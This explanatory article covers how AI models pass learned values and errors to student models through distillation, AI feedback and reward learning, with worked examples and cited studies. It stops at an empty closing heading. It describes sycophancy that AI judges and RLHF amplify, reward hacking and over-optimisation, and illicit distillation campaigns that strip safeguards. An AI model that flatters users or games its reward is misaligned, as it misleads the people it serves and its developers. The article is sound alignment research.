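# Learning Values from AI Teachers: How Errors Pass Between Generations of Models

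## What does it mean to learn values from another AI model?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their behaviour in two broad stages. During pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. During post-training, the developer trains it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. At first, people guided post-training by writing sample answers and recording which of two answers was better. AI models now do much of both jobs. A model whose answers, critiques or judgments are used to train another model is a teacher (sometimes called a demonstrator), and the model that learns from them is its student.

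Using one AI model to teach another saves a great deal of money and often produces better models. But the teacher's own training captured only roughly what people wanted. Its answers don't show which habits people meant to instil and which it learned by mistake, so a student may pick up both.

### One question, followed through training

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft. A short answer gives a time, six and a half minutes, and a tip about cold water. A long answer gives the same time after four paragraphs on egg sizes, altitude and the merits of steaming. Most people who ask would prefer the short answer.

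When asked this question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and therefore to every possible answer, and then samples from these probabilities. Its policy is the set of these probabilities across all prompts. Before any teaching, the policy might give the short and long answers equal probability (ignoring all other answers). A rollout is one complete output, including any reasoning before the answer.

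A reward function assigns a number to each answer to each prompt. The true objective, R, is the reward function that expresses what the people responsible for the training want. For the egg question, R might give the short answer 2 and the long one 1. The rest of the setup is needed because nobody can write R down for every prompt.

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person writes a good answer to a question about eggs, for example, and the developer adjusts the model to make that text more probable. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain that developers went beyond SFT because good written answers are expensive and there is seldom a single correct example of qualities such as tone or harmlessness, whereas people can compare two answers fairly easily.

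Such a comparison yields a preference label, a record of which of the two answers someone judged better. From many labels a developer trains a reward model, which can give any answer a score. The usual method assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(short beats long) = σ(r(short) − r(long)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the short answer has a score of 2 and the other answer has a score of 1, the short answer wins about 73 comparisons in 100. Training works in reverse, estimating the scores from the pattern of wins. Liu and colleagues point out that the labels determine only the differences between scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would fit just as well.

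In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained (the policy) then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer shifts the policy towards the answers that score well. The standard version maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that can drift freely may exploit its weaknesses without improving in any way people care about.

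Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps this procedure but replaces the people with a model. The model reads both egg answers and picks one, sometimes with instructions that include a constitution, which is a written list of principles. RLAIF is attractive partly because it is cheaper. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares the survey's title, Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more as of 2026 and that of an AI label at less than a cent.

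Finally, distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. A stronger model answers the egg question, and the student learns to reproduce the answer. In the older, stricter form, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives each possible next word, so it also learns how likely the teacher was to write "seven" instead of "six".

### The teacher's objective is a proxy

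The teacher in any of these procedures was itself trained. Its developer fitted a reward model to preference labels and trained the policy to score highly on it. The resulting model pursues something close to R, but not R itself. We call the systematic difference between the two the reward error, δ, so the teacher pursues R + δ.

In the egg example, suppose training gave the teacher a bias toward length that adds 2 points to the long answer, so it effectively scores the short answer 2 and the long one 3. As a judge, it picks the long answer in 73 comparisons out of 100, the exact reverse of the human result. The teacher's behaviour is good evidence of what its training rewarded but only indirect evidence of what people want, and how good that indirect evidence is depends on δ.

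Collecting more labels averages away random errors, such as a rater occasionally clicking the wrong button, but it doesn't reduce the systematic error δ. A developer who collects a million labels from one teacher therefore gets a very precise estimate of R + δ. Lambert offers a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. This is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and human raters share biases too, but it identifies the danger well.

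### Copying a teacher and optimising against it

A student model can learn from a teacher model in two ways, which expose it to the teacher's errors differently. In copying, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output, and training is finished when it behaves as the teacher does. In optimising, the student produces its own answers, and training favours those the teacher rates highly.

Suppose the teacher that prefers long answers gives the long answer 73% of the time, so a perfect copy does too. Suppose another student starts at 50%, and we optimise it against the teacher's scores with the penalty described above. The best policy multiplies the starting odds by e^(gap/τ), and the gap here is 1. The student then gives the long answer 73% of the time with τ = 1, 88% with τ = 0.5, and 98% with τ = 0.25. When τ is below 1, the student shows the teacher's error more strongly than the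 teacher does, even though the error in the teacher's scores has not changed.

Copying a teacher's written answers can pass on more kinds of error at once than optimising for its scores, though optimising can make a single error much larger. A score gives the student one number per answer, whereas a written answer also exposes it to the teacher's phrasing, assumptions, order of topics and sometimes name.

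In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student writes the answer and the teacher rates every word of it. Lambert gives the rating as the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that word minus the logarithm of the student's. The rating is zero once the two models' probabilities match, so the aim is still to copy the teacher. Developers use the method because a student trained only on the teacher's text has no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. One mistake leads to unfamiliar text, where the student makes more mistakes, and in the classical analysis of imitation the losses can grow with the square of the answer's length. Feedback on the student's own attempts can reduce this to growth in proportion to length, although Lambert warns that for language models the result is an analogy and not a guarantee.

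### Six routes from one model to another

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. They are a useful example because their makers published all of the training data, which commercial developers rarely do. The models' development included nearly every known way a teacher model can influence a student.

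The simplest way for a student model to learn values from a teacher is to copy its example answers. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.25 million examples using supervised fine-tuning (SFT). QwQ-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated most of the answers in mathematics, coding and precise instruction following. DeepSeek R1, from another Chinese company, generated those for general chat and safety. For the version without visible reasoning, the team replaced answers from older OpenAI models with answers from the newer GPT-4.1.

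The student also learns by copying when training uses critiques and revisions. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it, and the student trains on the final version. The critique determines what the student copies, even though it never appears in the training data. According to Lambert, the software company Cursor uses a related method for its coding model Composer 2.5, in which a judging model reads rollouts and inserts a hint where it finds a common bug, and the student learns to act as if it had seen the hint.

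Training on preference labels raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, either directly or through a reward model, rather than having the student copy an answer. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues built 200,000 pairs without a judge by counting the answer of a large Alibaba model, Qwen3 32B, as better than the answer of a tiny one, Qwen3 0.6B. An early 7-billion-parameter student's average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5 when they trained it to copy the large model's answers, but rose to 72.9 when they trained it to prefer those same answers over the tiny model's. Preference training teaches the difference between the two models, so the student also learns any trait that reliably separates them, whether or not that trait relates to quality.

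When a teacher model scores answers directly, the student is optimised to raise those scores. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, Qwen3 32B scored each of its chat answers between 0 and 1, in some cases comparing the answer with a reference. The team left out the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. They describe this omission as common practice and report that it did not lead to over-optimisation. Other developers have a model write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and then score answers against it. If the rubric for the egg question includes "discusses altitude", the long answer gets the higher score.

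Models also write and check the training tasks. The student is trained to pass tests, and the teacher influences what the student practises and what counts as a pass. For some of Olmo 3's coding problems, models rewrote the problem, produced a solution and wrote the test cases. The team kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and discarded the tests that the solution failed. This catches many mistakes, but not when the solution and the tests are based on the same misreading of the problem.

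The last route is pretraining, where the student learns to imitate model-written text along with everything else in the data. Some of this text gets in by accident because people publish chatbot output on the web. Developers also add some deliberately. The Olmo 3 team included instruction data and "thinking traces", the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer, in a late phase of pretraining that covered 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Errors that enter this way are probably the hardest to trace to a particular teacher.

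### How common the practice is

Olmo 3 is unusually open, but its methods appear to be common. Lambert, who is also an Olmo 3 author, writes that synthetic data has "largely won" as the source of example answers, with exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. The textbook lists Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among leading models trained with newer forms of distillation. For MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, specialist models jointly taught the final model. Even so, NVIDIA mixes human preference labels with AI feedback, the frontier laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage, and people still create the benchmarks and the reference answers behind them.

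Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as a legitimate method that frontier laboratories routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. But the post mainly accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, and when Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. The alleged uses cover several of the routes above. According to the post, DeepSeek collected answers and step-by-step reasoning, and also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade responses against rubrics.

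The dispute grew during 2026. A joint advisory on distillation from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026), a summary of press coverage, reports that a single Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a Chinese industry research institute, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the allegations an attempt to hold back Chinese firms. Not every Chinese company distills rivals' models. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*).

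Anthropic is a party to this dispute, and its February post explains how it attributed the traffic but doesn't include the records, so the exact volumes call for some caution. There is much less doubt that distillation between companies happens on a large scale, because Olmo 3 documents it openly.

Anthropic argues in a post that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards. The post reports no experiment to support this, but the reasoning is plausible. The distillation campaigns mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, and a student model trained on answers to coding questions gets few examples of refusals. So besides inheriting its teacher's errors, a student can fail to learn its teacher's good behavior.

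The allegations also suggest that chains of teachers already exist. The US agencies say that DeepSeek ran distillation campaigns against American models to train R1, and R1 wrote the chat and safety answers for Olmo 3's reasoning model. If the agencies are right, a habit of an American commercial model could have reached Olmo 3 without the Olmo team having any way to foresee it. The habit would have passed through two generations, where a generation is one round of training on data that a predecessor made or judged.

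### Passing on, growing, and being removable

Whether a student model inherits its teacher's error, whether the error grows over generations, and whether anyone can remove it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. Evidence about one is of little use in answering the others. For example, a student might inherit an error in full without it ever growing in later generations, while an error that is barely detectable after one generation might be serious after five.

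The error in the egg example, a preference for longer answers, also occurs in real models. Ettinger and colleagues found that AI judges tend to favour longer answers and that large models write longer answers than small ones. In a fifth of their GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was longer by about 540 tokens or more. They report that models trained on such data often learn the preference for length along with the preference for quality, and that these models' answers become much longer.

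The team also removed at least much of this verbosity by filtering, which means deleting training examples that show an unwanted trait. They limited the difference in length to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data, and the student's answers became substantially shorter. Some benchmark scores dropped at first, but after reinforcement learning the more concise model performed better. The team also deleted example answers that mentioned other AI developers, as well as reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, which suggests they expected the student to pick up such traits.

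We can't learn from Olmo 3 whether errors grow from one generation to the next. To find out, researchers would have to train a second student on Olmo 3's output and a third on the second's, and measure the errors at each step.

The success with length also came under favourable conditions. Length is easy to count, and the team already knew that users wanted less of it, so they had some knowledge of R that did not come from the teacher. For an error that nobody has named, a developer may have little to go on except the teacher's behaviour, which reflects only the sum of R and δ.

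## What can a learner infer from a teacher that pursues the wrong objective?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, such as a driver's route or a chatbot's answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a high reward. Researchers developed IRL largely to infer people's goals from their actions. The same methods work on an AI teacher, but they find the teacher's own reward, R + δ, when the learner needs R.

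Any such inference depends on an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, which researchers call a behavioural model. Someone who takes the long way home may enjoy the view or may be lost, and the route alone doesn't settle which. The simplest behavioural model is optimality, in which the demonstrator always picks the best option. A more forgiving one is the Boltzmann model, in which better answers are likelier but any answer is possible:

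P(answer) ∝ exp(r(answer) / β)

Here r is the answer's reward and β measures how random the choice is. The demonstrator almost always gives the highest-reward answer when β is near zero, and all answers are about equally likely when β is very large.

When the choice is between two answers, the Boltzmann model with β = 1 is the same formula that developers use to fit reward models to preference labels, so anyone who trains a reward model is doing a kind of IRL. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, copying through supervised fine-tuning also optimises the same objective as one form of IRL, and it shows how to recover a reward from the fine-tuned model.

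The Boltzmann model also has a firmer basis for AI teachers than for people, for whom it is only a convenient guess. In RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/τ). If all answers start out equally likely, this is exactly the Boltzmann model with β equal to τ.

### A teacher that overvalues flattery

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. The plain answer points out the flaw, and the flattering answer praises the plan. The true objective R gives the plain answer a score of 1 and the flattering answer a score of 0. The teacher's training overvalued flattery by 1.2, so the teacher gives the flattering answer 1.2 and the plain answer 1, and prefers the flattering answer by 0.2.

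This teacher flatters 55% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.1. It looks much worse at β = 0.1, but it pursues the same reward in both cases, only more consistently.

A learner with unlimited answers from the teacher can measure the odds of flattery exactly. The logarithm of those odds is the reward gap divided by β, so a learner that knows β recovers a preference of 0.2 for flattery. If β is 0.1 and the learner assumes it is 1, the learner infers a preference of 2.0 for flattery. The true value is a preference of 1 against flattery.

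A careless person who agrees with R might pick the plain answer only 60% of the time. This person makes many more mistakes than a good annotator, but the learner still correctly infers that R favors the plain answer.

| Source of the choices | Share of flattering answers | Preference inferred with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, β = 1 | 55% | 0.2 for flattery |
| Teacher, β = 0.1 | 88% | 2.0 for flattery |
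| Careless person | 40% | 0.4 for plain |
| True objective R | | 1 for plain (the correct value) |

More data helps the learner if it comes from the careless person, but hurts if it comes from the β = 1 teacher. When the person makes the choices, the majority favours the plain answer in about 97% of samples of 100 choices and in practically all samples of 1,000. When the teacher makes them, the majority favours the plain answer in about 13% of samples of 100 and in less than 0.1% of samples of 1,000.

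As with the egg question, optimising can make the error worse than copying does. A student that always gives the answer with the highest inferred reward never gives the plain answer, even though it inferred a preference of only 0.2.

### Random noise and systematic bias

The careless person and the flattering teacher fit the common view that human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased, which underlies Lambert's rule of thumb. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the human's judgement as R + ε, where ε is random noise with an average of zero, and the AI's as R + δ, where δ is the bias. Averaging over N labels shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√N but leaves the bias unchanged.

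Some technical papers assume this view. *ABC-Align* (2026) includes a simulation in which the true reward is a random weighting of 20 features, the human labels add random noise, and the AI teacher uses the true weights plus a fixed offset. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) likewise treats human labels as the standard and gives the AI judge a separate preference function. These are modelling choices, so they don't show whether people really err at random.

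Some human error looks random. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people compared clips of video games and mislabelled between 5% and 10% of them. Simulated mistakes at those rates made little difference in most games but did significant harm in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

But people also make the same mistakes as each other. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite the anchoring effect, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. Preference labels for chatbots show something similar. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method for searching a human preference dataset published by Anthropic for labels that lean towards sycophancy, meaning flattery or undue agreement.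 Annotators who judged the answers again without seeing the original labels disagreed with 55 of the 100 labels the method flagged most strongly, and with 33 of 100 chosen at random. If the errors were pure noise, a search aimed at sycophancy should do no better than random selection. The samples are small, and the annotators included some of the researchers, but the gap is hard to explain by carelessness alone.

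People's preference for flattery seems modest and uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of human preferences and finds that the preferred answers validate the user somewhat more on average. Ties were common, though, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Even a modest preference matters if training then optimises for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that when raters favour answers that affirm their own stance, the learned reward is also higher for agreement. The proof leaves out any error from having too few labels.

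Pooling ratings cancels only the errors that raters make independently. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that labelling conditions may shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, in which case their agreement would not prove their ratings accurate. This remains a hypothesis with a proposed audit, not an established effect.

Human annotators make systematic errors too, not just AI models. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) models every annotator's ratings, human or AI, as the truth plus systematic bias plus noise. The paper argues that distortions in how AI models turn their knowledge into ratings are more stable than people's and easier to modify. Because these distortions are stable, averaging doesn't remove them, but they are easier to measure and correct once someone has noticed them.

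The remaining difference between AI and human judges is one of degree. When many people label data, their biases partly cancel out, but labels from a single AI judge all repeat the same biases. The AI's bias may also be larger. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that AI judges favoured sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

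The learner in the flattery example could get β wrong by a factor of ten and still identify which answer the teacher preferred. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows exactly which mistakes of this kind a learner with unlimited data can make and still infer the teacher's preferences.

Suppose the learner assumes the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model, but the demonstrator behaves differently. The learner is still guaranteed to find the best behaviour if and only if the demonstrator always takes the best actions with the highest probability. The other probabilities can be almost anything.

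The careless person meets this condition, but the flattering teacher does not when judged against R. If training had overvalued flattery by 0.8, the teacher would still have preferred the plain answer by 0.2, and the learner would have found the right answer. So if a learner only needs to identify the best answer, a reward error does harm on the prompts where it changes which answer ranks first.

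Ranking all possible policies correctly is much harder. Skalse and Abate proved that, for this task, the Boltzmann learner can tolerate a wrong β but no other mistake. A wrong β multiplies every preference by the same factor, so their order does not change. It can still cause trouble when a developer combines the inferred reward with something else, since a preference of 2.0 for flattery will outweigh considerations that a preference of 0.2 would not. A learner that assumes the teacher is optimal cannot tolerate any mistake, even if it only needs to find the best behaviour.

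These results classify an inferred reward as right or wrong. A second paper by Skalse and Abate, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures how wrong it can be, on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank every policy identically and 1 is the maximum distance. It proves that for any behavioural model in which behaviour changes continuously with reward, including the Boltzmann model, some pairs of rewards are almost the maximum distance apart but produce almost identical behaviour.

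A change of one percentage point can reverse the ranking that a learner infers from a nearly indifferent teacher. If the teacher flatters 50.5% of the time, a learner with β = 1 infers a preference of 0.02 for flattery. If it flatters 49.5% of the time, the learner infers a preference of 0.02 for plain answers. The theorem is stronger than this example because it holds even when all the candidate rewards have the same overall size.

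In tasks with several steps, the learner also has to assume a discount rate, which is how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The 2023 paper supposed that a slightly wrong discount rate would lead to a slightly wrong reward. The 2024 paper proved that an error in the discount rate, however small, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one, and so can a small error about how actions change the situation. The discount result doesn't apply where actions have no effect on what comes next, so it has little bearing on a chatbot's answer to a single question. It matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks.

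These are all worst-case theorems, so they show that bad cases exist but not that they are common. Skalse and Abate note that a learner might avoid some of these cases by considering only a restricted set of rewards, provided the set still contains the true one.

### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both the reward and the behavioural model, so a learner cannot avoid the danger of a wrong model just by inferring it from the same data as the reward. They describe a demonstrator as a reward paired with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. The learner sees only the behaviour that the pair produces.

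Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the demonstrator could have a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. A learner therefore cannot rule out any reward function by observing the demonstrator, even if it can already predict everything the demonstrator will do.

A teacher that flatters on every prompt may value flattery and pursue it competently, value plain answers but reliably choose the opposite, or value nothing and flatter out of habit. All three explanations predict the same answers to every possible question.

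When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann defined simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and showed that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to identify the demonstrator's true reward. Given the demonstrator's behaviour, a few extra lines of code can define a reward of 1 for doing whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else. Under that reward the demonstrator never makes a mistake, and the explanation is about as short as any explanation can be. A few lines can also reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner choose actions with the lowest score instead of the highest. The behaviour stays the same, so a learner guided by simplicity can't distinguish a reward R from its opposite, −R.

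The result assumes a programming language in which these basic operations are short, because the length of a program depends on the language. The further claim, that a sensible account of human values and biases is more complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture based on considerations such as how much detail a full description of the anchoring effect would need. The point about reversed signs does not depend on that conjecture.

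People nevertheless infer each other's wishes all the time, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, and a learner cannot get them from any amount of observation.

An AI teacher is an easier case in one respect, because its developer may know a good deal about the planner from the starting model, the size of the penalty and the training records. That knowledge can help recover the reward the teacher pursues, but it doesn't identify which part of that reward people intended. Separating R from δ therefore still requires a normative assumption.

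### Treating a stated objective as evidence

A learner can usefully assume that whoever wrote the objective did a reasonable job for the situations they had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this assumption. The robot treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted, taking into account the setting the designer wrote it for.

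In their main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps of dirt and grass and never thinks of lava. On those maps, a reward that penalises lava and a reward that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the stated reward is equally good evidence for both. The robot should conclude that it doesn't know how the designer feels about lava. In symbols, for a candidate true reward w:

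P(w | stated reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(V(w) / β) / Z(w)

V(w) is how well the robot would do, judged by w, if it followed the stated reward in the training setting. β now sets how careless the designer is assumed to be, and Z(w) is a correction that keeps a candidate from gaining credit just for scoring everything highly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps. The training maps contained no lava, and the test maps contained 5%. A robot that took its reward literally drove across the lava when that was the quickest route. A robot that used inverse reward design, and then planned for the worst of the plausible rewards, reliably avoided lava in the simpler versions of the task. It also avoided lava when it had only raw sensor readings and no terrain labels. Both robots did worse when the designer had defined the reward through a terrain classifier. The classifier sometimes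 mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to use raw sensor readings to account for behaviour planned with the classifier's terrain labels.

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also misses unexpected opportunities, such as a giant pot of gold. The researchers suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

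The method also applies to an AI teacher. If developers tested the teacher only on good business plans, where praise is also accurate, a reward for accuracy and a reward for praise would look equally plausible, and a student should be unsure what to do with a bad plan. But if the developers also tested it on bad plans and the raters liked the praise, a student using the method would take their approval as evidence that people want flattery. The method can correct for cases the developers left out, but not for raters who consistently misjudge the answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple, and leave systematic bias to future work.

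### Recovering the rewards of trained language models

Researchers have begun to apply IRL to language models whose training reward they know, so they can compare the inferred reward with the real one. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small open models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then paired non-toxic outputs from the trained models with toxic outputs from the original models, and fitted a new reward that scored the non-toxic outputs higher.

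The recovered reward classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 88.52% for the 410-million-parameter model. When the original RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers also retrained models on the recovered rewards. The smaller model's toxic output rate was 12.4% before any reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one.

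These figures have two qualifications. First, the researchers chose the pairs by toxicity, so they told the method which trait to look for. Second, many different rewards fitted the same behaviour. Among the 60 versions they saved during one run, eight performed similarly well but gave different scores, some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But the developer has to base that choice on something other than the model's behaviour, as the theory predicts.

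Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and did not specify the trait in advance. Their method relies on the formula for the ideal RLHF policy. If training multiplied each answer's probability by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward, then comparing the model's probabilities before and after training gives r, up to a constant for each prompt. In practice, they mixed one answer from the trained model with four from the starting model and trained a network to identify the trained model's answer. They used the network's score as the recovered reward.

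Across five known reward models, the recovered reward agreed with the original on 83.8–87.8% of comparisons between two answers, with a rank correlation of 0.81–0.89. New models trained on the recovered rewards were nearly as good as the originals, winning 45.8–49.2% of head-to-head comparisons. These results are strong evidence that a language model's behaviour contains most of the information in its training reward.

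The method requires both the starting model and the trained one, but a developer who learns from a commercial chatbot usually has access only to the trained one. Comparing the two models also reveals only what RLHF changed. If the starting model already flattered users 70% of the time and the trained model does the same, the recovered reward shows no preference for flattery.

Beigi and colleagues also looked for faults in the recovered reward. They split it into thousands of small features and searched for those that contributed unusually strongly to known cases of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. This step requires roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples, and they acknowledge that it may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated.

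*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) shows how a written standard can stand in for such examples. The researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, choose between answers under the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They then fitted a reward to those choices, with a weight for each named behaviour. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted reward gave it a positive weight. The researchers could recognise this error by comparing the reward with the constitution. They also fitted a version in which an undesirable behaviour cannot have a positive weight. This constraint is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, because people had to decide which behaviours were undesirable, and the reward fitted to Gemma's choices alone had favoured one of them.

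## How should errors build up over generations, according to theory?

A developer who can't separate R from δ trains students on their sum. The harm depends on how strongly the training pushes towards high scores. Once students become teachers themselves, it also depends on what each generation starts from and what judges it.

### One round of training

Developers usually measure how far training has moved a policy from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a starting policy π0, it is

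KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π0(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. In words, it is the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become, averaged over the answers the new policy gives. A policy that hasn't moved has a KL divergence of zero. Going from an even split between two answers to a 55:45 split costs 0.005, going to 88:12 costs 0.33, and always giving the same answer costs 0.69.

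The developer looks for the policy that maximises

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π‖π0),

where r is the judge's score and β, written τ in the egg example, is the strength of the penalty. To see why the best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β), take the candidate policy

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β · log Z. When we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, the π0 terms cancel and leave

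β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π* itself. If the judge is an AI teacher with a reward error, its score is R + δ, and the student becomes

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp((R(y) + δ(y)) / β).

The teacher in the business-plan example overvalued flattery by 1.2 and so preferred the flattering answer by 0.2. With β = 1, a student that starts out flattering half the time ends up doing so 55% of the time. The same training with an accurate judge would have cut flattery to 27%.

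*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* extends this from two answers to any number. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(r/β) among the starting policy's answers, meaning that exp(r/β) is higher on average for answers that show the behaviour than for those that don't. If the starting policy almost never flatters, training has little to amplify. But the exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase flattery even if flattering answers score worse on average.

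The same paper tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, the researchers scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The answers that agreed had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers generated many answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on these questions and fell on the others.

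### When the score rises and quality falls

The formula treats δ as fixed, but a reward model's errors usually get worse as the student moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on. The reward model's score then keeps rising while true quality levels off and falls. This over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

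Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the standard measurements. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

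d(α − γd) when they sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-n), and
d(α − γ log d) under reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and γ to the data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, so a developer who goes that far loses everything the training had gained. They settled on this curve using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of γ, so quality fell more slowly.

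They suggest that two kinds of error produce this shape. The first is noise in the reward model's scores, which means that selecting for high scores partly selects answers that were overrated by chance. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, each extra point of score brings only half a point of quality, which slows progress but doesn't reverse it. The second is error on answers unlike any in the training data, and this probably causes the decline. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns to favour length, and the student eventually writes answers that are far too long.

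*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that training on preference labels without a separate reward model also leads to overoptimization, and that the reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too.

The more preference data a developer has, the further it can safely optimise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that in a simplified model the largest achievable gain in true reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The best K therefore grows with log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the useful K but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. In the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, a curve in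 √log M explained 95–99% of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in log M fitted nearly as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the square root.

In both sets of experiments, the gold model's score counts as the truth. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation, since labels can differ from what people want. If the labels came from the flattering teacher, the "gold" score would itself be R + δ, and a student stopped at the peak of the curve would still flatter.

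### Does collecting fresh labels help?

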